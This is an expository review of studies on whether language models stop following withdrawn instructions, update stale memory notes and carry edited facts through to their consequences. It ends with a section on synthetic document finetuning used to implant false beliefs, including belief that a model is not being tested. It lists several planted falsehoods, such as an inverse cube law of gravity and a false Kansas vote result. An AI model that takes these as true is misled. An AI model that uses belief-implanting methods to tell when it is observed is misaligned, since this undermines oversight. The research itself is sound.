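Chance can't explain these rates. When the study instead gave models a single list of the final requirements, without the withdrawn one, none of 2,968 replies relapsed. The cause of the rise is less clear. All the extra instructions have the same form, so with eight requested and one withdrawn, seven nearly identical ones remain. The model may be completing a familiar pattern, in which case eight unrelated instructions might have less effect. Time since the withdrawal made no measurable difference. About 23% of replies relapsed immediately after it, and the rate didn't rise over the next eight turns.

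The conversations also contain only the user's messages. The model writes one program at the end, so it never wrote the withdrawn function while that instruction was in force, although the definition requires it to have adopted the instruction. The study infers adoption from the model's following about 98% of the instructions in force. In an ordinary conversation, the model would also see its own earlier programs containing the old function, which might make relapse more common.

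Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2.7-Code, didn't relapse once in about 600 conversations each. Leaving out one empty function is easy for such models, so finding out whether they have the same weakness requires harder tests.

### When one requirement replaces another

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, built a harder test called Intent-Eval from 414 tasks in mathematics, code, database queries and calls to software tools. In one task a chef buys four bags of onions, each weighing 50 pounds, at $1.50 a pound, and the model has to work out the cost. The user reveals these details one message at a time. The conversation has four versions, which differ in what happens after the user has mentioned the four bags:

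- In *Original*, the user simply continues with the remaining details.
- In *Neutral*, the user asks two clarifying questions about the number of bags.
- In *Retained*, the user proposes changing the number to two, then rejects the idea.
- In *Revised*, the user makes the same proposal and accepts it.

The right answer is $150 in *Revised* and $300 in the other three. For comparison, Chen and colleagues also put each task into a single message, including one version that states the changed task directly, with no mention of four bags. These are the averages for eight models:

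| Task | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| With clarifying questions (*Neutral*) | – | 51.0% |
| Change proposed and rejected (*Retained*) | 84.2% | 47.4% |
| Change proposed and accepted (*Revised*) | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Changed task stated directly | 90.9% | – |

Only *Revised* contains a superseded requirement, because a rejected proposal was never in force. In conversation, the accepted change lowered scores by 5.6 points compared with *Original*. But the clarifying questions, which left the task unchanged, lowered them by 4.4 points, so the replaced requirement itself may account for only about one point. Spreading the task over several messages lowered scores by 36 points, far more than any of the changes.

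However, *Neutral* is not a steady baseline for every model. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 88% of the code tasks in both *Original* and *Revised* but only 58% in *Neutral*, which has two harmless questions in place of a real change. This suggests that something other than confusion about requirements affected the scores.

In the single messages, which avoid the problem of scattered details, scores were 5.7 points lower with the accepted change than when the changed task was stated directly. The wording may explain some of that drop. The onion message first states that the chef bought four bags, then adds as a "last minute thought" that the chef bought two, followed by "Okay, let's do that." It never states that the two bags replace the four, so a careful reader might add them together.

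In one *Revised* conversation, somebody with a $2,400 pay cheque put half into retirement savings and spent 20% on a car. The user then raised the car payment to 21%, which leaves $696, but Claude Sonnet 5 still used 20% and answered $720. GPT-5.6-Luna made the reverse mistake in a *Retained* conversation, calculating somebody's earnings with a pay rate that the user had rejected.

To estimate how common such mistakes are, Chen and colleagues looked at answers that were right in *Original* but wrong after a proposal. The replaced requirement appeared in 31% of the new errors in *Revised*, and the rejected proposal appeared in 60% of those in *Retained*. These percentages are probably upper limits on how often the old or rejected value caused the error, because the check counted any appearance of it, even in an explanation. The researchers don't report how often the same values appear in correct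 answers.

Repeated proposals reduce accuracy further. After a user had proposed and rejected four different changes, the accuracy of four models was 20.8 points below *Original*, compared with 8.1 points after four clarifying exchanges.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combines many changes in one conversation. In the hardest condition, the user may state up to five values for one requirement before settling on the final one, and may also add and withdraw up to five constraints. The researchers kept a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would change the grade. Claude Opus 4.7 completely solved 59% of 125 tasks when it received the final task in one message, but only 18% when it had to work out the same task from the changing conversation. Seven other recent models dropped from 58–64% to 19–26%.

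Zhang and colleagues tested whether long conversations alone could cause such a drop. Their control gives the whole task in the first turn, then adds neutral confirmations to match the length of the changing conversation. The average score, which gives partial credit, was 0.73 in the control, 0.78 for a single message and 0.47 for the changing conversation. Length is therefore a minor factor. But the control also removes the need to collect requirements scattered over many turns, which alone lowered scores by 36 points in Intent-Eval. A fairer control would reveal the same requirements gradually without changing any of them.

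### Fifty turns with changing rules

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) uses much longer conversations. The researchers extracted 1,446 rules about form and style, such as a ban on pronouns, from real conversations with chatbots. They simulated users who ask 50 questions in a row and replace their rule every five or ten turns. Another language model judged whether each reply followed the current rule.

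Whenever the user replaced the rule, accuracy averaged over eleven models returned to its first-turn level, so models do detect the replacement and apply the new rule at first. Over the following turns, accuracy often fell faster than it had after the first rule. Some decline is normal in long conversations, since accuracy also dropped by 26% on average when one rule applied throughout.

The faster decline could mean that models drift back to the previous rule, but SEQUOR can't show whether they do because it scores replies only against the current rule. A reply that breaks the current rule may or may not follow the previous one. An evaluator could find out by checking the same replies against the previous rule. They would need to subtract chance matches, because Canaverde and colleagues accepted rules that up to 30% of replies follow even when the model hasn't been given the rule.

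### Stating the current rules and following them

Asking a model which instructions now apply is a quick but sometimes misleading way to check whether it has registered a withdrawal. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav trained Llama-3.1-8B to list, before each reply, the rules in force and those the user had withdrawn. In conversations with familiar kinds of rule, the list was exactly right in 92% of turns, but the replies followed 26% of the withdrawn rules, up from 11% before training. Mistaken lists probably can't explain all of this, since only 8% of turns had one.

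A version trained on the same conversations without lists relapsed at a rate of 23%, so writing the lists did not cause the increase in relapse. Even training on single messages that contained no withdrawals raised the rate, from 11 to 15%. Varshney and Yadav conclude that teaching a model to obey instructions also makes it harder for the model to stop following withdrawn ones. Results from a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, support this less well. Its relapse rate was already 23% on a test that included unfamiliar rules, and the training barely changed it.

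The researchers then added training on pairs of replies. In most pairs, the worse reply followed a withdrawn rule and the better one did not. This sharply reduced relapse in the Llama model without improving its lists:

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Lists exactly right | Withdrawn rules still followed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no list requested | – | 11% |
| Untrained, list requested | 0.3% | 16% |
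| Trained to write lists | 92% | 26% |
| Also trained against relapse | 89% | 4% |

An evaluator who looked only at the lists would rate the last two versions about equally, although one relapses six times as often as the other. The same evaluator would rank the untrained model far below the version trained to write lists, although the untrained model relapses less. The untrained model scores 0.3% partly because one omitted or misnamed rule makes the whole list wrong. It might do better if asked about a single rule.

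The results for the trained versions still show that knowing about a withdrawal and acting on it are separate abilities, at least in a model of this size. Only the model's behaviour can show whether the withdrawal worked, but asking the model about it is useful for finding the cause of a relapse. A wrong answer suggests that the model missed or misunderstood the withdrawal, while a right answer followed by the old behaviour suggests that it failed to apply what it knew.

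Zhang and colleagues gave a model an accurate list of the current requirements alongside the conversation. This raised its average score from 0.37 to 0.55, still well below the 0.78 for a single message.

Studies disagree on whether it helps to remind a model that a rule no longer applies. In *Dead text or binding clause?*, a one-sentence reminder lowered Qwen3-8B's relapse rate from 13.5% to 8.7%, while an irrelevant sentence of similar length left it at 14.0%. A note that described what to do instead lowered the rate to 4.7%. *StateWise* restated all the rules with every request and put the withdrawn ones under a "do not follow" heading, which raised the untrained Llama model's relapse rate from 13% to 38%. Listing only the rules in force left it at about 15%. The studies used different models and kinds of rule, and *Dead text or binding clause?* mentioned one withdrawn rule once, whereas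 *StateWise* repeated all of them at every turn. Reminders may therefore reduce relapses when used sparingly and increase them when they keep repeating old rules, but nobody has tested this directly.

Removing the old instruction from the model's input is more reliable. When *Dead text or binding clause?* replaced the conversation with a list of current requirements, relapse disappeared, as expected, since the withdrawn rule was no longer in the input. However, the share of replies without readable code rose from 0.2% to 6%.

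### Changes the user never announces

Assistants with long-term memory face a harder problem, because people rarely tell an assistant which of its notes are out of date. Chao and colleagues built STALE around *implicit conflict*, their term for when a later remark makes an earlier belief about the user wrong without anyone saying so. For example, a user mentions cycling to work every day, then months later asks how to recover from a leg broken while playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should stop suggesting it.

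In some scenarios both remarks concern the same thing, as when someone who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In others the change has a knock-on effect, as the broken leg has on the commute. Chao and colleagues placed both remarks in a history of up to 150,000 tokens, filled mostly with unrelated conversations. Each of the 400 scenarios has three questions, 1,200 in total:

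- A *direct question* asks whether the old belief still holds ("does the user still commute by cycling?").
- A *false premise* takes the old belief for granted, for instance by asking for a maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- A *practical request* mentions neither remark but depends on the change, such as a request for this week's commute plan.

The table gives the percentage of correct replies, first for changes to the same thing and then for knock-on effects. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems built on GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% overall without them.

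| System | Direct question | False premise | Practical request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without a memory system, noticed 92% of the simpler changes when asked directly, but went along with the outdated premise in 70% of the same scenarios. Testing with direct questions again overestimates how well a model will behave.

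LightMem's failures began when it stored the new remark. It often retrieved the old note at that point but marked only 3.3% of these notes for updating, so both versions stayed in memory as if equally valid. Failure to find the new remark later was not the main problem, since LightMem retrieved it for 68% of the practical requests and still gave wrong replies in 79% of those cases.

When a user makes a new remark, CUPMem, which Chao and colleagues built, immediately decides which old notes it affects and marks them as stale. CUPMem handles false premises very well, but it did worse than Gemini on practical requests, so marking a note as stale doesn't ensure that the model plans around the change.

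Some of STALE's expected answers are open to dispute. In one scenario, the user has settled into life in Portland and later finds that dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on a trip. A model that doesn't infer a move may be reasonably cautious.

### Controls for memory tests

STALE also has no control scenarios in which the old note is still right, so a system that treated every old note as outdated could score well. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that leaves a team and returns after the others have changed the plan. In one test, half the cases were controls in which the old information was still valid, and in the other half it was out of date. Wiping the agent's memory rejected all the outdated information but also lost all the valid information.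 TRACE, which checks each note when the agent returns, kept more than 92% of the valid information and rejected more than 98% of the outdated information.

Xiong and colleagues also adapted STALE's knock-on scenarios to this setting. Gemini 3 Flash scored 89% with TRACE and 70% with the best of the other methods they compared. In the original test, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46% on knock-on scenarios. The difference suggests that STALE's low scores depend on how the test presents the memory as well as on the models' ability to notice a change.

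*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) compares questions about changed and unchanged facts. Of its 100 questions, 74 concern a fact for which memory holds both an older and a newer value, and 26 concern a fact with no older value. With the full memory in the prompt, the model correctly answered 11 of the 74 questions about changed facts and all 26 about unchanged facts.

The old notes may not be the only cause of this contrast. Without any memory, the model could answer 19 of the 26 questions and none of the 74. The newer values are artificial, so they may contradict both the older note and what the model learned in training. A better control would use artificial facts that never changed.

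Grading replies only as right or wrong can miss milder effects of old notes. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes a user who asked for resources on Indian classical music theory. The agent recommended suitable ones but connected them to the user's former interest in the texts and rhythms of the Pacific Islands. Comparing the reply with one from an agent that never had the old note would reveal the note's influence, as the same kind of comparison does for withdrawn instructions.

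No published study seems to have tested whether a model keeps following a behavioural rule that its developer trained into it and later revised. The closest result is from *BabelSafe* (2026), which covers a safety classifier whose developers added new rules in a second stage of training instead of replacing old ones.

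## Whether an edited fact changes its consequences

An outdated fact in a model's weights is harder to remove than an old instruction or note in its input, which a developer can delete. *Knowledge editing* methods replace one such fact at a time. Edits are useful for experiments because the evaluator knows which fact changed and can check whether the model's other answers changed with it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the further changes that should follow from an edit *ripple effects*.

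### How an edit changes the weights

Each layer of a language model includes a small network called an MLP. In its last step, the MLP multiplies a list of numbers, the *key* **k**, by a weight matrix *W*. The result is another list, the *value* **v**, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where this step matters for facts. They added random noise to a subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring a middle layer's MLP output at the last token of the name recovered up to 6.6 of those points. They concluded that *W* works like a lookup table, in which the key identifies the subject and the value encodes facts about it.

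Their editing method, ROME, changes one entry of this table in three steps:

1. Run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts and average the resulting keys. The average is **k**\*.
2. Search for a value **v**\* that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty discourages values that change how the model continues "[subject] is a".
3. Change the matrix so that **k**\* leads to **v**\*:

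Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹**k**\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (**v**\* − W**k**\*) / ((C⁻¹**k**\*)ᵀ**k**\*).

The matrix *C* records how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by **k**\* gives exactly **v**\*. For any other key **k**, the output moves in the same direction, but only by the fraction

(C⁻¹**k**\*)ᵀ**k** / (C⁻¹**k**\*)ᵀ**k**\*.

Suppose keys have two numbers, *C* is the identity matrix and **k**\* is (1, 0). A similar key, (0.9, 0.2), then gets 90% of the change, and a dissimilar one, (0.1, 0.9), gets 10%. The edit therefore spreads to subjects with similar keys, whether or not the new fact is relevant to them. The formula does not represent the fact's consequences. Meng and colleagues note that edits work in only one direction. Changing "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" does not change "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", which needs a separate edit.

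MEMIT (2023) extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit (2025) also protects facts that are not being edited. It collects the keys of a large sample of existing knowledge in a matrix K₀ and allows only changes Δ for which ΔK₀ is approximately zero, so the outputs for those keys stay nearly the same. This could also protect outdated facts that should change along with the edit.

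The protection is far from complete. In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) made 1,000 successive edits to Llama 3. MEMIT left the model unable to answer anything correctly. With AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer 96.5% of the time but kept only 16.5% of the related facts it had known before. Their method, SUIT, which restricts the key to features specific to the subject, kept 71.9%.

### Six tests for one edit

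Editing looked almost solved on the early tests, which checked only whether the edit worked and whether answers about similar subjects stayed the same. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 deliberately false facts, for these tests. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in 100% of cases and in 96.4% of rephrased ones. The right answer remained more probable for 75.4% of similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before editing.

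Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits to test whether editing a fact also changes its consequences. In their main example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Question after the edit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Composition I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
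| Composition II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

Both kinds of composition combine the edited fact with another one. In the first, the model must identify Prince's new sibling and then recall a fact about him. In the second, it must work out that Prince founded the record label and then name his new sibling.

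The benchmark has 2,000 edits based on facts recently added to Wikidata, 1,000 false edits about randomly chosen subjects, and 1,000 false edits about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues wrote question templates and logical rules by hand for 54 relations, which gave roughly 19 to 27 questions per edit.

MQuAKE, which Zhong and colleagues published the same year, focuses on *multi-hop* questions, whose answers depend on a chain of facts. For instance, after an edit that makes Keir Starmer Britain's prime minister, an evaluator might ask what year the British prime minister was born. The model has to connect the office to Starmer and Starmer to 1962. These questions resemble the two composition tests but don't cover rules such as the one that makes siblinghood mutual. A wrong answer also doesn't show which link failed, so the evaluator needs to ask about each link separately.

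### The first results

In 2023, Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and an older method, MEND, on four models of up to 20 billion parameters. Average scores over the six tests ranged from 38 to 66%. Scores on aliases were high, at least 86.8% in every setting. Scores on logical generalisation depended heavily on the subject. With ROME, GPT-J scored 53.8% on false facts about random subjects and 5.5% on false facts about popular ones, perhaps because more of a model's stored facts depend on a popular subject.

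Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights. It beat ROME by 29 points on average for LLaMA and by more than 10 for GPT-NeoX.

Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failed questions for each of three models edited with ROME, and found that the model had kept its original answer in only 20 to 27% of them. In the rest, it either declined to answer, with phrases such as "a mystery", or produced a wrong name or unrelated text. A low consequence score therefore doesn't show that the model still holds the old belief.

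### What recent runs found

Park and colleagues ran 100 separate edits about popular subjects through the six tests in 2025:

| Method | Logical generalisation | Composition I | Composition II | Aliases | Preservation | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| SUIT | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

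The newer methods handle aliases perfectly and fail completely on the second kind of composition. ROME's design suggests a reason. The edit takes effect when the model processes the subject's name, which appears in "Prince Roger Nelson" but not in the question about the founder of Paisley Park Records. By the time the model has identified the founder as Prince, it may have passed the layers that hold the edit.

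*The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. On 120 edits, ROME and MEMIT scored between 0.00 and 0.04 on the second composition test. Two methods that steer activations in later layers, without changing weights, scored 0.24 to 0.45. However, the steering methods use a separate detector to decide whether a question concerns the edit, so the choice of layer may not fully explain the difference. They also got the edited fact itself right only 45 to 82% of the time, compared with 96 to 99% for ROME.

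Scores for the same method vary widely between studies. MEMIT scored 0.13 on aliases in Park and colleagues' run, 0.79 on Llama 2 in Cao and colleagues' and 0.93 on GPT-2 with the real facts in the original study. The studies use different models and count different edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also used 100 edits about popular subjects, but scored consequences only for edits that had succeeded, which left between 18 and 99 edits depending on the condition. A method that succeeds only on easy edits can therefore score well.

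### Editing the consequences too

If an edit doesn't change its consequences on its own, a developer can work them out first and edit them too. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) automated this. The researchers searched Wikidata for relations that regularly go together, such as "mother" and "spouse of the father", and prompted the model to judge which of the resulting rules are generally true. When an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, the "mother" rule applies, so ChainEdit prompts the model for Carol's spouse, gets "Mary", and edits in both that Carol is Alice's father and that Mary is Alice's mother.

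With ChainEdit, MEMIT's score on logical generalisation rose from 18.6% to 58.7% on Llama 3. Its combined score for the two kinds of composition rose only slightly, from 34.3% to 37.4%. ChainEdit gives the model the conclusions as further edits, so the model doesn't learn to draw them itself. How well this works depends on whether the rule list covers the question. The researchers mined rules for the relations that RippleEdits tests, so coverage may be worse elsewhere.

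Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, try to make an edit change the fact's consequences as well. Their method builds on MEND, which trains a second network to turn the ordinary training signal from a new fact into a better weight change. MEND trains this network so that the edited model can answer a rephrased version of the fact, whereas PropMEND trains it so that the edited model can answer questions about the fact's consequences. Most of the improvement came from this change. In one comparison, going back to rephrased questions lowered the score from 56.7% to 10.6%.

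Liu and colleagues separated questions whose answer appears word for word in the edit from questions whose answer doesn't. On the second group, a small Llama model scored 9.2% without any edit, 12.7% with MEMIT and 22.4% with PropMEND. Putting the new fact in the prompt also gave 22.4%.

Many of these questions concerned obscure people, so the researchers also invented biographies that involve well-known countries, companies and other entities. In one, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, and one question is what currency is used in the country where he was born. PropMEND scored 64.0% when its training had included the same entities and relations, and 17.7% when both were new. A much larger second network, trained on 30,000 examples instead of 4,000, raised the score to 98.5% for familiar entities and relations, but only to 17.8% for new ones. Training therefore seems to teach PropMEND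 particular kinds of inference, with little transfer to others.

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (June 2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues also proposed a method to limit the damage from editing. They first tested five existing editors on GPT-J. On average, the edits changed 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but also broke 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same.

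Their method, JNO, lists both groups of facts before each edit. It then chooses the new values for all the changing facts together, and keeps a change smaller when the fact's key resembles the key of something to preserve. If the planned values still don't produce the intended answers, JNO refuses the edit. These are the results on Llama 3, where the researchers counted refused edits too:

| Measure | Best earlier method | JNO |
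|---|---|---|
| Edited fact correct | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| Logical generalisation | 63.1% | 72.1% |
| Both kinds of composition | 49.3% | 58.2% |
| Aliases | 68.5% | 73.3% |
| Relation specificity | 58.7% | 72.4% |
| Preservation | 49.7% | 63.8% |

JNO loses about three points on the edited fact and gains on everything else, but more than a quarter of its answers about unaffected relations are still wrong. The earlier methods' scores also can't be compared with those from other studies, because Huang and colleagues gave every method the list of related facts to edit. This probably explains why MEMIT scored 58.3% on logical generalisation here, almost exactly its score with ChainEdit and three times its score alone.

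### Counting only the consequences a model could work out

A model can accept an edit and still lack another fact it needs. If it doesn't know the names of Keir Starmer's siblings, it can't say who the siblings of the British prime minister are, however well the edit has spread. Many evaluators therefore check beforehand whether the model knows the other premises and drop the questions where it doesn't. Here is an invented example with 100 consequence questions and two models:

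| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Other premises known | 80 questions, 32 right | 40 questions, 24 right |
| Other premises not known | 20 questions, 2 right | 60 questions, 3 right |
| Score on all questions | 34% | 27% |
| Score where the premises are known | 40% | 60% |

Model A scores higher on the full set because it has learned more facts, but Model B is better at combining the edit with the facts it has learned, which is the ability the test should measure.

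Dong and colleagues made this correction on Llama 3 with MEMIT-Merge, an improved version of MEMIT. Without ChainEdit, the logical generalisation score rose only from 19.3% to 19.5%, so missing premises did not explain the low score. With ChainEdit, the score rose from 61.5% to 71.0%. On a small Qwen model without ChainEdit, the correction lowered the score from 22.3% to 17.5%.

Putting the missing premise in the prompt, without ChainEdit, raised logical generalisation to 33.1% and the combined composition score from 33.2% to 68.4%. Part of the composition gain may come from copying, because a premise that states Carminowe's profession already contains the answer to a question about the profession of Prince's sibling.

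Liu and colleagues chose not to filter, because filtering gives each model a different set of questions. In the example above, Model B's 40 questions may be easier than Model A's 80. It would help to report both scores and a third for the questions whose premises every model gets right.

### Facts that never happened

Most editing tests use false facts. One RippleEdits example changes Bill Gates's spouse to Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina. Critics object that such an edit poorly represents a real update, because it contradicts much of what the model has learned and nobody can say what else would be true if the false fact were true.

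False facts are useful for testing edits because the model can't have learned them in training, so a new answer must come from the edit. The available results also don't suggest that edits generalise much better when the facts are real. With MEMIT on GPT-2, logical generalisation was 21.8% for the real recent facts in RippleEdits, compared with 58.4% for false facts about random subjects and 6.7% for false facts about popular ones. The three groups involve different people and relations, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of a fact being true.

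Real updates also require a model to keep the old answer for earlier dates, which false edits leave out. After Takaichi takes office, Fumio Kishida is still the correct answer for Japan's prime minister in 2022. None of the six RippleEdits tests covers an earlier date, so a method that erased all the earlier answers could still get a perfect score. A real reform, such as the redrawing of Vietnam's provinces, is a better test in this respect.

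### When the test supplies part of the answer

Yang and colleagues objected in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) that evaluations often give the model part of the answer. In *teacher forcing*, a common practice, the evaluator supplies the correct earlier tokens before checking each new one. Suppose the right answer is "Sanae Takaichi", with one token for each name, and the model would have written "Fumio Kishida". It gets the first token wrong, but after the evaluator supplies "Sanae", it may well continue with "Takaichi" and score 50% for a stale answer.

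Park and colleagues describe this kind of scoring for zsRE, a widely used set of questions. Llama 3 scored 35.9% on it before any editing, although it rarely gave the expected answer in the expected form.

Teacher forcing does no harm if the evaluator requires every token to be right, because the model would then have written the same tokens by itself. But the test doesn't check what the model writes afterwards, so an answer that begins with the new name and then returns to the old one would pass.

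A test is also easier if it compares the probabilities of only two answers, as Hossain and colleagues did, because the model might have written a third. Park and colleagues found that after 1,000 AlphaEdit changes in batches of 100, Llama 3 still gave the right answer a higher probability than the alternative for 72.7% of related facts, but produced the right answer for only 31.0%. ROME's 100% score on CounterFact in 2022 came from comparing two answers.

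RippleEdits avoids both problems by letting the model write up to 20 tokens, but the edit can still contain the answer. In Liu and colleagues' test set, it did for 1,373 of the 2,959 questions about facts that should change. Training all of a model's weights on the new sentence scored 76.0% on those questions and 7.8% on the rest, which test real consequences, or about 39% overall. Putting the sentence in the prompt scored 36.7% and 22.4%, or 29% overall. The combined score would favour training, although training left the model slightly worse at real consequences than before the edit.

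### What should change with a fact

In 2024, Hase and colleagues raised the further objection that logic alone doesn't determine which other beliefs should change, because an edit can create a contradiction that the model could remove in several ways.

The Prince example has this problem. Cohen and colleagues expect his mother to stay the same when he gains a sibling. But under one of their rules, a person's mother is also the mother of that person's sibling, so Carminowe's mother would become Prince's mother. Dong and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with fathers. If Alice and Carol become siblings, Alice's father might have adopted Carol, or Carol's father might have adopted Alice. Either adoption would satisfy the rule, but each requires different edits. ChainEdit's rules can represent both options, leaving the user to choose.

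Other expected consequences are likely but not certain. When Lionel Messi changes teams, he may move to another country, but he doesn't have to. In another of Cohen and colleagues' examples, Rome becomes part of France. The Colosseum would then certainly be in France, but it's far less certain that Romans would speak French.

This objection doesn't apply to consequences that must follow from the facts. If Takaichi is prime minister of Japan and is a woman, then Japan has had a woman as prime minister, however the change came about. An evaluator can mark a model wrong for missing a consequence of this kind. For consequences that are only likely, the edit could describe the event behind the change, such as an adoption, instead of just its result. If the change really happened, the evaluator can simply look up what else changed.

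## How deeply a trained-in fact is believed

A one-sentence edit doesn't specify what else changed along with the fact. *Synthetic document finetuning* removes much of this ambiguity by starting from a long description of a world where the new fact is true. A language model then writes thousands of documents set in that world, and researchers train the target model on them. So far, researchers have mostly implanted false facts, for example to see how a model behaves when it wrongly believes that nobody is testing it. Apollo Research's *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026) describes regular use of the technique at a safety laboratory.

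A model trained on a new fact may state it when asked directly but fail to use it when a task only touches on the subject, or abandon it when a user objects. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) uses the term *belief depth* for how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training.

### From one claim to 40,000 documents

One of their false claims is that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The procedure has four steps:

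1. Write several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, with background, reasons and consequences. For the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, the description can settle whether a year on Earth keeps its length.
2. Have a language model list kinds of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), then ideas for each kind, then write the documents and revise each one.
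3. Put a short tag at the start of every document, which the model sees but doesn't learn to predict, and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. Train the finished model on this mixture to predict the next token.

The third step makes models less likely to bring up the implanted fact where it doesn't belong, as they did without the tag and the web pages. For example, one model that had learned false trial results for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. With the tag, the model learns to raise the subject mainly when the tag is present.

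The main experiments implanted one fact at a time into Llama 3.3 70B. Each used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, which cost roughly $80 to generate. Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

### Three measures of depth

Slocum and colleagues measured belief depth in three ways:

- *Use in related tasks.* The model writes code for a smart oven, answers a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries, or estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. The last task depends on the claim only indirectly, because hotter ovens wear out sooner.
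- *Resistance to scrutiny and argument.* The researchers tell the model that it has just learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also ask it to find the errors in a text that contains the claim, and have a second model argue against it over four turns.
- *Likeness to true facts inside the model.* A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classifies the implanted claim and the truth it replaced.

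For the first two measures, another language model judged whether each response better matched the false claim or the truth. It skipped ambiguous responses, so the scores cover only answers that revealed a belief. This matters most for events after the model's training cutoff, where the unmodified model declined to answer half of the direct questions and the finetuned model declined a fifth.

The researchers compared synthetic documents with two methods that take less compute. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and used the most effective one. For weight editing, they split the description into single-sentence facts and inserted them with AlphaEdit.

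AlphaEdit did poorly on every measure, and adding more edits per fact didn't reliably help. Prompted models used the claims in related tasks about as readily as finetuned models did, but often abandoned them under pressure. One claim was that Kansas voters had removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022, by 52% to 48%, when in fact they rejected the proposal. When told that it had just learned something false, the prompted model went back to the real result, while the finetuned model repeated the invented one. The finetuned model also defended the invented result to the end of the debate.

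Longer reasoning didn't undo the training either. Qwen3-32B reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens about whether its knowledge was reliable, yet it changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues suggest that models may not have learned to use reasoning to question what they believe.

### Which claims took hold

The 24 claims ranged from plausible news to obvious nonsense, and plausibility largely decided the outcome.

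| Kind of claim | Number | Example | Result with synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad government failed in December 2024 | Held under challenge |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections | Held under challenge |
| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held under challenge |
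| Egregious falsehood | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way |

Finetuning on an egregious falsehood can leave a model only partly believing it. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. The probability that the model gave, before training, to the false option in a multiple-choice question accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well training implanted different claims.

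Standard probes classified most implanted claims as true and the facts those claims replaced as false. They did the same for prompted models, which drop the claim under pressure, so passing this test is weak evidence of belief. The researchers built a stricter test with a smaller Llama model. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts, added 20 others they had not implanted, and trained each probe to separate true from false on all but one of the facts. These *adversarial probes* detected most of the false claims but missed all of the events after the cutoff and three of the five before it.

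Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The probes partly tracked whether a statement sounded normal or surprising, and the synthetic documents contained words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text.

### Consistency matters more than realism

To find out which features of the documents increase belief, Slocum and colleagues started with documents that sometimes contradicted the description, referred to the claim only vaguely, and still had placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had a language model correct one kind of fault at a time. Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly each raised belief substantially, while making the documents more realistic had much less effect. Whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none made no difference.

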